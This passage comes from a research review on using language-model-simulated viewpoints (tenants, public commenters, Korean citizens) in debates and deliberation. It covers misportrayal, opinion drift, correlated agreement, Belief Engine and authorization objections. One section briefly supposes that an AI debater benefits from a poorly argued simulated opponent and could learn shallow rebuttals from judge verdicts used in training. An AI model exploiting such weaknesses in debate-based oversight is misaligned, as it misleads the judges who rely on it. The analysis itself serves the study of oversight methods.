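Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the text that models learn from. Most of it does not identify who wrote it, so a model learns about blind people largely from passages that mention blindness, many of them written by sighted people. This would also explain the result for White people. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention being White, so passages that do mention it often come from others.

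Their explanation of flattening is that training rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. This is probably incomplete. Suppose 70% of writers on some question say yes and 30% say no. A model that gives "yes" a probability of p has an average training loss of

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = 0.7. Predicting text therefore teaches a model to reproduce the split, at least in principle. The most common answer takes over only if something else pushes the model towards it.

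A likely cause is the training on instructions and human ratings that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a model that had been through this training. The model correctly described a distribution as 70% one answer and 30% the other, but when asked 200 separate times to draw an answer from it, the model gave the first answer every time. Kang and colleagues avoided such models when generating life stories because they considered models without this later training more varied.

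A council might learn more about the range of tenants' opinions by asking a model for a single summary than by questioning 200 simulated tenants. But a summary can't replace a debate panel, which needs separate speakers to argue with each other.

Adding personas seems to increase variety more than describing each one at greater length. Yao divided 20 personas into four groups and found that 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. Some of that difference is due to chance, since two random halves of the answers from models without personas differed by about 30% on the same measure. Raising the temperature had almost no effect. Personas reduced the number of opinions per question from 338 to 204 but made them more varied.

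A varied panel isn't necessarily accurate. A panel of simulated tenants could score very well on Yao's measures of variety even if no real tenant held their opinions.

### Model critiques compared with real public comments

The test closest to what a debate needs is *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), which uses arguments about real policies. US federal agencies publish proposed rules and invite public comment before deciding. *DOCKET* collected 42.3 million of these comments. For 558 sets of proposals, it asked five models what commenters would say and compared the answers with 43,371 distinct claims commenters had made.

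Precision and recall here are the same measures as the validity and coverage described earlier for housing panels. Low precision means the model produced many claims that no commenter made, and low recall means it missed many that commenters did make. The researchers tested each model without a persona and then with seven personas, including a union, a company, an advocacy group and a private individual, and pooled the claims from all seven.

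| Model | Precision | Recall | Precision with personas | Recall with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 40.4% | 19.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% | 20.3% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 33.3% | 32.5% | 45.6% |

Even with seven personas, the models missed about 40% or more of what people said. Spangher and colleagues attribute most of the gain in recall to the number of claims, because most models wrote three to six times as many with personas. But Llama-3.3-70B wrote only about half as many claims with personas as without, and its recall still rose by 12 points, so the number of claims can't explain its gain.

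More than half of the models' claims addressed topics that commenters had discussed but made points that no commenter had made. Nobody checked how many of these points were good, so it is unclear how much they would add to argument surfacing.

The models were much better at sounding like commenters. Between 72% and 82% of the ways they framed arguments also appeared in real comments, but they used very different kinds of argument from people. About 60% of GPT-5-mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's. People appealed to values in 27% of their claims and to personal experience in 6%, compared with 4.5% and 0.8% for GPT-5-mini. Only 5% of GPT-5-mini's claims opposed the agency's proposal, compared with 30% of people's, and 86% of its claims asked for changes.

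To see which groups of commenters the models sided with, Spangher and colleagues also counted how often a model and a commenter agreed when both made a point about the same thing. The table gives the results without personas, and its last column shows how often other commenters agreed with each group.

| Group | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
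| Government bodies | 68% | 65% | 66% | 47% | 68% | – |
| Industry | 59% | 60% | 68% | 44% | 55% | 77% |
| Individuals | 57% | 59% | 63% | 41% | 49% | 86% |
| Advocacy groups | 56% | 55% | 62% | 44% | 49% | 71% |
| Expert organisations | 49% | 51% | 63% | 42% | 40% | – |
| Unions | 38% | 48% | 61% | 26% | 46% | – |

Four of the five models agreed least with unions. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models have a skewed perspective, but their own checks weaken the case that the models represent unions especially poorly. Commenters also agreed least with unions when the researchers compared claims from different proposals at the same agency, doing so 14% of the time, compared with 23% to 36% for every other group. The researchers had only six comparisons between unions and other commenters on the same proposal, too few to include in the table. The models also reproduced unions' claims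 about as often as expected from the number of claims unions made. The stronger finding is that all five models agreed with commenters less often than commenters agreed with one another.

Giving a model a persona, such as a union or a company, did little to make it raise the points that group really makes. Personas matched their own group's claims 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance would predict, and other groups' claims 1.03 to 1.07 times as often. Personas had a larger effect on which side the model took. GPT-5 agreed with unions 76% of the time when it wrote as a government body and 51% when it wrote as a private individual.

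Spangher and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the legal language of a proposed rule makes models write more like lawyers and officials, whatever the persona. They also suggest that the models lack information about what each group wants. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules raised its precision from 18.1% to 24.7%, which supports this idea, but its recall fell from 37.8% to 28.6%.

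Most people never comment on federal rules, so those who do are also not typical of their groups. A model that reproduced every comment perfectly would still not show what most union members think. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether models find the right arguments than of whether they get average opinions right.

### Which groups simulations serve worst

Each study examined different groups, so the results can't be used to rank the groups. The evidence of misportrayal is most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, because it appeared on both personal and political questions. This evidence comes only from Americans, with about 100 answers per group, and from models available in 2023. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in newer models trained in the same way, but they make no claim about models trained differently.

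Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine models they tested poorly matched the opinions of people aged 65 or over, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. One possible reason is that almost none of the people who rated answers for OpenAI's early instruction-following models were 65 or over. That can't be the whole explanation, because models not trained on such ratings also matched these groups poorly. The study covers more questions than Wang and colleagues' study, but it tested even older models.

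In Kang and colleagues' tests, simulated Republicans usually matched their real counterparts less closely than simulated Democrats did. In one exception, simulations that used Qwen2-72B and the long histories matched Republicans slightly better than Democrats in the survey about subverting democracy.

Simulated viewpoints may be least accurate for groups that write little online. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's people have never used the internet, so training data probably represents them poorly, but none of these studies tested that. The same could be true of the lodgers in the rent debate if most of the training data about lodgers comes from landlords and housing officials.

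### What the errors do to a debate

None of these studies put simulated viewpoints before a judge, so they don't show how often a misrepresentation would change a verdict. But each of the four errors could mislead a judge in a different way.

Simulations that flatten the differences within a group can remove an objection. Suppose one tenant in ten is a lodger without a lease, and only lodgers would point out that rent control leaves them unprotected. Twenty real tenants chosen at random would include at least one lodger about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Twenty simulated tenants who all give the typical tenant's answer would never raise the point. Questioning more of them would not help, and their agreement could make the judge more confident that nothing is missing.

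If a model gives the wrong reasons for a group's position, the position can become easy to rebut. Three quarters of the unions' claims in *DOCKET* were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. A simulated union might oppose a rule on machinery because the agency has defined a term badly. If the AI defending the rule corrects the definition, the judge might decide that it has answered the union. The judge would not have heard about the workers who could lose fingers. If developers used that verdict for training, the AI would learn that correcting definitions is enough.

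When simulated views are wrong on average, a group can seem to accept an answer it would reject. For example, a simulated panel that, like GPT-5-mini, rarely opposes anything might ask for a longer notice period and clearer wording in the housing plan. The AI could make both changes and win the panel's approval, even if many real tenants wanted the council to drop the plan.

Simulations that misstate how far apart two groups' views are mislead a judge about compromise. If simulated tenants and landlords are closer in their views than real ones, as Kang and colleagues' simulated parties were, a compromise will look easier than it is. If they are too far apart, the judge may reject a compromise that both sides would have accepted.

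Debate normally protects the judge by giving each side a reason to expose the other's mistakes. This protection fails when the mistake is arguing a position poorly. For example, if an AI simulating a tenant argues badly for tenants, the AI defending a housing plan has no reason to point this out, because a weak opponent helps it win.

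## How simulated viewpoints change during a debate

Drift is the movement of a simulated viewpoint away from its assigned position during a debate. For example, a simulated tenant might enter the housing debate in favour of rent control and three rounds later favour looser zoning. The tenant may have changed position because the landlord had the better argument, because everyone else disagreed, or because the underlying model favours looser zoning and returned to that opinion as the debate went on. The transcript can look the same in each case, so the council might wrongly credit the landlord's argument.

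Some changes of position are not caused by the other speakers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o and kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. When each copy reconsidered without seeing the others' answers, 37% of the answers changed. Among the copies that had kept their answer in that test, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer once they saw what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Sorting switches this way requires an answer key, which does not exist for open-ended questions such as whether to adopt rent control.

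The reasons a model gives for changing its mind may not be what changed it. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, made small models answer immediately after reading messages from other copies, before writing any reasoning. Of the answers that changed, 49% to 65% already matched the model's final answer at that point, compared with 13% to 35% when models reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning that followed a change therefore probably justified a choice the model had already made.

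Models can say they agree during a debate without changing their position. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) had models without personas debate 50 opinion questions. The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to seek common ground and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile, but their final choice matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) tested models facing scripted peers who all insisted on a wrong answer. Models that gave in often still carried a trace of their original premise in their internal activity, so a stated consensus can hide disagreement.

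### Early evidence of drift

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to play 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats with invented life stories. A Republican, a Democrat and a third agent told only "You are an American" debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Between rounds, each agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

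The third agent, which represented the model's default opinion, hardly moved, and the partisans moved towards it. On every topic except immigration, the default was closer to the Democrat's view, so the Republican shifted the most. The partisans still drifted towards the default when the third agent was absent, and so did pairs of Republicans talking to each other. Real partisans may instead become more polarised, as like-minded party supporters did after discussion in an experiment in England cited by Taubenfeld and colleagues.

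To test whether the default caused the drift, the researchers changed the default in another model, Mistral 7B, by training it on 2,000 answers from a Republican persona. They then repeated the debates with the original persona prompts. All the agents, including the Democrats, shifted towards Republican views. This is good evidence that the default influenced where the debates ended, at least in the small models of the time.

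Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, studied pressure from the group. GPT-3.5 played people of different nationalities, who discussed international relations in groups of five and gave private answers before and after. Baltaji and colleagues looked for three kinds of inconstancy:

- Conformity is voicing the group's opinion in the discussion while giving a different one in private, both before and after.
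- Confabulation is ending with an opinion that the agent did not hold at the start and nobody proposed in the discussion.
- Impersonation is taking on someone else's persona, as if an agent playing a Syrian began a message "As an American".

Agents who started out alone against four others changed their private answer 46% of the time, and 88% of those who changed ended with the group's answer. Some opening speakers changed their expressed view before anyone else had spoken, apparently because the prompt listed the other participants' nationalities. Even when all five agents began in agreement, 15% of private answers changed, so not every change came from pressure to join a majority. Confabulation accounted for about 1% of final answers. Impersonation occurred about once in 200 messages when the agents were collaborating, and much less often when they were told to debate and stand firm.

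To know whether simulated viewpoints drift too much, researchers need to know how much people's opinions change in discussion. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 2,788 Americans discussing controversial topics in 697 groups of four, then simulated each participant. Opinions converged much more in the simulated groups than in the real ones. Training three small models on the human conversations reduced this excess convergence, but the simulated participants still did not change their opinions in the same way as the real ones.

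### A survey of simulated Koreans

None of these experiments showed how much the agents would still drift if they could not hear one another. Researchers at KAIST and Seoul National University tested this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, after checking whether their agents' initial opinions were realistic.

One study gave 640 Korean personas, each with a short life story, eight policy questions from two national surveys, with two positions to choose from on each question. When GPT-6-sol played the personas, the share choosing a given position differed from the share in the matching group of real people by an average of 29 percentage points. The five other models tested did about as badly.

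The personas also did poorly at showing which groups were more supportive. In 110 comparisons between two groups, such as men and women, GPT-6-sol's personas matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times. For example, 53% of real Koreans aged 60 and over supported strict environmental penalties, compared with 49% of those in their twenties. Among the personas, support was 32% in the older group and 39% in the younger one.

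Giving GPT-6-sol a persona's sex, age, education and region reduced its average error on the eight questions from 41 points to 30. Adding the life story didn't reduce the error further; it was 31 points. Personas from the same demographic group were also much more alike than real people in the same group, which is another case of flattening.

### Debates in which nobody hears anyone else

Each debate had six personas, three on each side. They spoke once per round for three rounds and answered a private survey before the debate and after each round. Depending on the question, 35% to 50% of the personas simulated by GPT-6-sol changed sides. As the debate went on, the personas responded to one another more and nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave.

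The researchers then repeated the debates as sealed monologues, in which the same agents still spoke three times but each could see only its own earlier statements. The final split between the two positions was nearly the same. The table shows the percentage choosing the first position, with GPT-6-sol playing the agents. It omits one of the eight questions because too few personas chose the second position to fill a balanced room.

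| First position / second position | Real public | All 640 personas | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment / economic growth | 68 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Environmental penalties / voluntary action | 54 | 43 | 42 | 33 |
| Climate adaptation / renewable energy | 70 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Renewable energy / recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 25 | 24 |
| More childcare / better curriculum | 58 | 79 | 93 | 97 |
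| Tax breaks for families / cash | 56 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Easier home loans / reserved housing | 53 | 98 | 95 | 93 |

Every room started evenly split, and on average the rooms ended up favoring the side that most of the 640 personas had chosen before any discussion. In five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was less than half an agent out of six, which is too small to matter. The difference may have been larger in the sixth model, Qwen-3.8-flash.

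Agents moved this far in the sealed monologue without hearing anyone else, so the movement in a debate isn't evidence that they persuaded one another. The other speakers may still have had an effect. Room by room, debates differed from monologues by about a third of an agent more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. The effect was largest for environmental penalties, the only question that divided the personas fairly evenly. An agent that listened to others could also reach the same position as one that only talked to itself.

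The control also leaves the cause of the drift unclear. Some of the drift may come from personas in balanced rooms who had given a rare answer by chance and would have answered differently a second time. But when the agents retook the survey without speaking, only 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed and the rooms stayed close to an even split, so most of the movement appeared only once the agents had written out their views. They may have persuaded themselves, or the model's default opinion may have entered through what they wrote.

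This helps explain a result that seems to point the other way. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) used strongly committed personas, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies for electric cars a moral necessity. Without discussion, every agent in all five models stayed on its original side through 20 rounds of surveys. With discussion, 60% of Claude Opus 5's agents and 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were still on their original side at the end, as were all of GPT-4.1's and Gemini 3.7 Flash's.

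Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues conclude that interaction causes the drift. But their agents wrote no statements in the version without a discussion, so it resembles the Korean team's repeated survey more than its monologue. They acknowledge that this control can't show whether the drift came from hearing others or from writing. Their results do show that drift depends heavily on the model.

### Comparison with a real citizens' panel

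In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They answered surveys before receiving information, after studying the issue, and after deliberating for three days. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* built 498 agents from the records of people who answered the first survey. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

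| | At first | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

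Throughout the debate, the real panel favoured resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. The simulations were better at showing which groups were more supportive. They got the order right in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, perhaps because the agents knew which party their real counterparts supported.

The panel's steady 59% excludes undecided people, who made up 35.8% of the panel at first and only 3.3% at the end. Among all panellists, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The real deliberation seems to have helped people make up their minds without favouring either side much. It included expert presentations, questions and moderators, which the simulation lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion.

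When asked directly, all six models correctly identified the real panel's recommendation, which was to resume construction. Giving the reactors a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the panel's result, so recall of the real outcome doesn't explain the mismatch.

Another test varied only the stated source of an argument. Each agent read a statement opposing its position, attributed to another participant, an expert, the agent's own previous turn or no one. With GPT-6-sol, 18% of agents switched sides when the statement was attributed to another participant, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, 75% when it had no source and 93% when it was attributed to the agent itself. This counts against peer pressure as the main cause of drift here, although one participant exerts less pressure than a unanimous group. Batra and colleagues likewise found that models were more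 influenced by another model's text when it was labelled as their own.

### Holding a viewpoint in place

Reminding agents of their position is a simple way to prevent drift. In the debates about the eight policy questions, the researchers added a line naming the agent's chosen side to the first prompt. Without this line, 40% to 49% of each model's agents changed sides. With it, none of GPT-6-sol's agents did, and 1% to 15% of the other models' did. Having each agent argue for its side in an opening speech worked about as well.

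The reminder seems to work through what the agent writes afterward. In one experiment with GPT-6-sol, no agent changed sides after arguing for its position. When the researchers removed the agents' own statements from the survey prompt, 47% changed sides, while removing an ally's statements made no difference. The agents may have been trying to stay consistent with their earlier statements or treating the assigned position as an instruction.

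A vote among agents that can't be persuaded mostly reflects the positions they were assigned, so it can't show which argument was better. Reminding the Shin-Kori agents which side their real counterparts had first chosen brought the final totals closer to the real panel's. But 30% to 49% of the reminded agents had just given a different answer after reading the summaries, and 88% to 100% of those ended on the side named in the reminder.

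Fixed positions matter less if someone other than the debaters gives the verdict, as in an ordinary two-answer debate. A council could remind its simulated tenant and landlord of their positions, so that both cases get a full hearing, and then ignore how they vote. It would also need to be wary of judging the debate by how thoughtful it sounds, because in the Korean study, rooms where nobody changed sides scored at least as high for respect, justification and responding to others as rooms where many did.

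Training can also keep a viewpoint stable. Taubenfeld and colleagues suggest that a trained viewpoint lasts better than one set by a persona prompt, but they tested this by shifting the opinions of one model that played every agent. Their most heavily trained version of Mistral dropped from 59.0% to 48.6% on a test of general knowledge. A different training method shifted Mistral's opinions even further and lowered its score by only two points.

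### Belief Engine

Instead of stopping all movement, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, make it possible to trace. Their system calculates an agent's position outside the language model and tells the model what position to express. It works in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the arguments from each message and marks them as for or against the proposition.
2. The system scores each argument's strength, s, from 0 to 1. If two arguments on the same side are nearly identical, only the stronger one counts.
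3. It stores the arguments in a memory that researchers can inspect.
4. It recalculates the agent's position from all the arguments that count.
5. The language model writes a reply that expresses this position, using arguments from the memory.

An argument in favour adds ln(1 + sγ) to a running total, L, and an argument against subtracts the same amount. For the agent's starting arguments, γ is a setting called anchoring, and for arguments from the debate, it is a setting called uptake. The agent's position is then

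S = 2 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ) − 1,

which runs from −1 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour).

Suppose a simulated tenant starts with three arguments for rent control, each of strength 0.8, and anchoring is 0.5. The tenant's position is 0.47. The tenant then hears four new arguments against rent control, also of strength 0.8. Whether the tenant changes sides depends on uptake, which the designer chooses. If uptake is 0.5, the position falls to −0.17, and the tenant opposes rent control. If uptake is 0.1, the position falls only to 0.34, and the tenant still supports rent control.

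The settings worked as intended. In debates about compulsory voting, agents played by GPT-4o-mini moved from about 0.93 to 0.81 with an uptake of 0.2, and to −0.49 with an uptake of 1. Yang and colleagues ran other debates between agents starting at 0.75 and −0.75, a gap of 1.5. After 15 rounds, the average gap was 0.53 with Belief Engine, 1.12 when a prompt told the agents to reconsider after each message, and 1.02 when they could also retrieve earlier arguments. A smaller gap isn't necessarily more realistic, since simulated groups already tend to converge too much.

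A better test of realism used data from 2,495 people in Chuang and colleagues' discussions. Yang and colleagues gave Belief Engine each person's initial opinion and the arguments that person had received, then compared its prediction with the person's final opinion. The typical error was 0.466 on the scale from −1 to 1, slightly lower than the 0.489 error from assuming that nobody changed their mind.

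People's reactions varied too much for one rule to fit them all. More than half (1,379) did not change their opinion, 542 moved toward the arguments they received, and 400 moved the opposite way. Belief Engine could fit the 542 much better, with an error of 0.395, but only with settings chosen for that group, and nobody could know who belonged to it until afterwards.

Belief Engine lets a council see which argument shifted the tenant's view and how much weight that argument had, but not whether it deserved that weight. The strength scores come from a language model or a program trained on ratings by members of the public, so an argument that sounds good may count for more than it should.

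### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose six simulated residents all accept an AI's housing plan. If each had a 30% chance of accepting a bad plan and they judged independently, all six would accept a bad plan only 0.07% of the time (0.3⁶). But if all six repeat the opinion of one underlying model, and that model accepts bad plans 30% of the time, all six will accept a bad plan 30% of the time. Their unanimous approval then gives the council no more evidence than a single answer would.

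Batra and colleagues measured this loss of independence in debates between three copies of one model. They expressed it as the equivalent number of independent voters,

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ measures how closely the copies' successes and failures go together. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and n is 3. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and n is 1. On questions where the copies disagreed at first, three copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate. When they reconsidered alone, they were worth 1.70 to 2.10. In shorter debates, unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the copies worked alone.

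These copies had no personas, and the models were small. Personas might make the copies more independent, but the Korean experiment gives little reason to rely on that. Its agents had different life stories and opposite starting positions, yet they moved to the same side without hearing one another. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* also predicts that a group's shared bias can appear suddenly once the pressure to conform passes a threshold. A panel that looks balanced in small trials might therefore shift to one side after a small change in the set-up.

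Using models from several companies helps only where their defaults differ. In the Korean survey, the share of personas who preferred easier home loans to reserved housing ranged from 16% to 100% across the six models, so a panel drawn from all six would have disagreed. But on help for families, only 2% to 11% of each model's personas preferred tax breaks to cash, compared with 56% of real people, so the same panel would have agreed almost unanimously on the less popular option.

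The risk is greatest when the same model also wrote the plan, because the plan is then likely to reflect the opinion the residents drift towards. A council could run the panel a second time as sealed monologues, in which the residents hear no defence of the plan. If they still come to accept it, their acceptance in the debate is no evidence that the defence was good. An objection can be useful even after the resident who raised it has changed sides. If the simulated lodger points out in the first round that the plan leaves people without a lease unprotected, and accepts the plan in the third, the council can still check whether the plan protects people without a lease.

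## Keeping the people represented in the process

The council can check the simulated lodger's point about people without a lease, no matter who raised it, but if the simulated lodger adds that most lodgers oppose the plan, the council would have to ask real lodgers to check that.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* distinguishes between using AI agents to simulate a population and using them to surface arguments. Its simulated Koreans misjudged public opinion, and their views drifted even when they couldn't hear anyone else, so the researchers reject population simulation. They are more hopeful about surfacing arguments, because the same agents gave varied reasons on both sides. But the surveys they used recorded people's opinions without their reasons, so they couldn't test whether real Koreans would have made those arguments.

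Their position assumes that a judge can assess an argument without knowing who holds it. That is true of the missing lease, but less true of a claim such as "moving would force my children to change schools", which matters more to a council if it describes thousands of families than just one. A simulated tenant can raise the point, but someone then has to find out how common the problem is.

### Whether simulated deliberation differs in kind

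In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Maurice Flechtner argues that simulated democratic deliberation differs from real deliberation "not in fidelity but in kind". The first premise is that people deliberate on a contested question to work out together how their different reasons bear on the options, even if they still disagree at the end. The second is that groups of language models don't do this, however polite and well-reasoned their discussions look.

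Flechtner tested the models with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate statements about the issue and rank the possible policies, both before and after the discussion. For each pair of participants, one correlation measures how similar their ratings are, and another how similar their rankings are. The group's score is

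DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations).

If a tenant's and a landlord's ratings have a correlation of −0.5 and their rankings have a correlation of −0.4, the gap is 0.1 and the pair scores 0.8. They disagree in both, but their different reasons account for their different conclusions. Two tenants with a correlation of 0.8 for ratings and only 0.2 for rankings score −0.2, because they share their reasons but still want different policies.

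The main study covers 1,980 sessions, a third of which were controls with no discussion. In each session, five models considered one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In a pilot of 60 discussions, the models were given personas based on assembly members' survey answers.

| | Real assemblies | Models without personas | Models with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 | 27.7 |
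| Change in DRI after discussion | +0.099 | +0.029 | −0.058 |

The drop for models with personas could be due to chance. Models without personas scored 2.94 out of 4 on respect, justification and similar qualities, almost the same as the 2.98 that people scored, so a council reading the transcripts would not notice a problem.

These results count against treating a simulated assembly's conclusion as if a real assembly had reached it, but they are weaker evidence that simulated and real assemblies differ in kind. Most groups without personas were five copies of one model with the same instructions and no randomness in their choice of words, so some of their similarity comes from the set-up. Giving the models personas raised the spread of views above the human level. The remaining evidence, that discussion didn't improve the persona groups' scores, comes from three topics and two models. Flechtner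 also limits the conclusion to current models without special training, whereas a difference in kind would be expected to hold for future or specially trained models too.

However good the models became, simulated tenants, unlike real ones, would not have to live with the result. If only simulated tenants accept a compromise, nobody has agreed to it, whereas real tenants who accept one can complain if the council breaks its side.

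Flechtner still allows models as tools, for example to summarise information or suggest considerations people may have missed, as long as people decide what counts as a good reason. Argument surfacing is this kind of use.

### An imperfect stand-in for an absent voice

Defenders of simulated viewpoints reply that many discussions take place without the people they affect, and that a rough guess at what those people would say may be better than nothing. This defence holds only if the real people can't take part, the simulation adds something the other participants would have missed, and using it doesn't make anyone less likely to invite the real people next time.

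In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried such a simulation at a three-day assembly where 19 undergraduates discussed how to make their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered and already cared about the subject, and the assembly included no university staff. For half an hour, groups of four or five drafted questions for a panel of experts while their tool transcribed what they said. GPT-4o then used the transcript to invent three people the decisions might affect, such as a local business owner or a member of the facilities staff. Each group chose one and spent another half hour on what that person disagreed with or found missing.

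The students strongly agreed that the tool had started discussion of missing perspectives. Two groups recommended questions about costs to small businesses that closely followed ones the tool had generated. Most of the generated questions went unused, though, and students found some too general. The students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had spent the day in other discussions, so Fulay and Roy don't credit the tool with the change.

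The trial supports the claim that a simulation can add something, but it had no control group, so it can't show that the tool worked better than asking "Who is missing?" One student wanted to hear from the business owner because the persona resembled "people like my mom", so the group already had some of the knowledge.

Flechtner objects that tools that use a model to represent absent people assume it can weigh trade-offs as those people would. In a comparison of 54 models with 526 assembly members, the models scored lower on average on the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), although most did about as well as people. But a model can point out that business owners face costs without weighing trade-offs as a business owner would.

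The real people could probably have taken part, since the facilities staff worked at the same university and someone could have phoned a local business. Fulay and Roy did not ask either group what they thought of the personas representing them. One student feared that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" by becoming a poor substitute for them. A single trial can't show whether organisations with such a tool invite fewer people.

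The defence is stronger when the simulation only has to suggest what to prepare for, because planners lose little by preparing for a problem, such as a blocked exit, that never occurs. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes emergency planners who used simulations to improve volunteer training and evacuation procedures, not to forecast what a crowd would do.

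### Accuracy and authorization

A critic may object that a simulated lodger gets lodgers wrong, or that no lodger asked it to speak for them. Better data could answer the first objection. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, describes how accurate the simulation would have to be. A model can copy a group's vocabulary or its average survey answers without reproducing how members make trade-offs, disagree among themselves and respond when their own interests are at stake. Neuman thinks only a model that reproduces these patterns should count as a serious simulation of a group's reasoning.

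The objection about authorization would remain even if the simulated lodger matched real lodgers perfectly. Neuman would say that the council still owed lodgers a hearing, because people have political standing as well as opinions. Consulting only a model of them would be "technocratic ventriloquism". Neuman holds that affected people must be able to correct how a model represents them, contest how much weight it gives their views and take part in the institutions that act on its advice. This is an argument from democratic principle, so no experiment could settle it, and someone who thinks only the quality of the decision matters could reject it.

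That person might prefer the AI representative described in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), which acts in people's best interests even when they would vote otherwise. Such a representative needs authorization even more, because it can't be justified by showing that it says what people would have said.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, point out that accurate simulations can also do harm. An accurate simulation of immigrants could help a government design better services or find the most effective way to deport them. For groups that have suffered discrimination, the records used to check a simulation partly result from that discrimination. If landlords have long refused to rent to a group, and a model correctly predicts where its members live, the effects of those refusals may appear to be a neutral finding. Luo and colleagues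 conclude that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Members of the population should help choose the scenarios and outcomes from the start, and have a formal way to contest how officials interpret the results.

A United Nations research institute faced the authorization objection in 2025. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) tested Ask Amina, an avatar that simulated a refugee in a camp in Chad. In 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, a reporter talked to the avatar, which described in the first person how it had fled Sudan. According to TechCrunch's *A United Nations research institute created an AI refugee avatar*, people who tried the avatars said that refugees should speak for themselves. Albrecht called the project an exploration, not a solution for the UN. A better model would make Amina's story more convincing, but the avatar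 would still be giving testimony about a journey it never made.

The objection is strongest when a statement's weight depends on who makes it, as with testimony or consent. It is weak against the point about leases, which is true or false whoever raises it. The objection therefore mostly does not apply to surfacing arguments, as long as nobody presents them as the lodgers' own.

Authorization doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public website where an AI agent interviews each user and then joins deliberations on the user's behalf. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have agreed with what their agents wrote, but the option to correct an agent doesn't protect users who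 don't use it. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were also more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, although only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, makes correction a part of every discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

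1. About five people each spend five minutes writing down their opinion in private.
2. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system selects the drafts with the best predicted results.
3. The participants rank these drafts, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
4. The system uses the criticisms to write new versions, which the participants also rank.
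5. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

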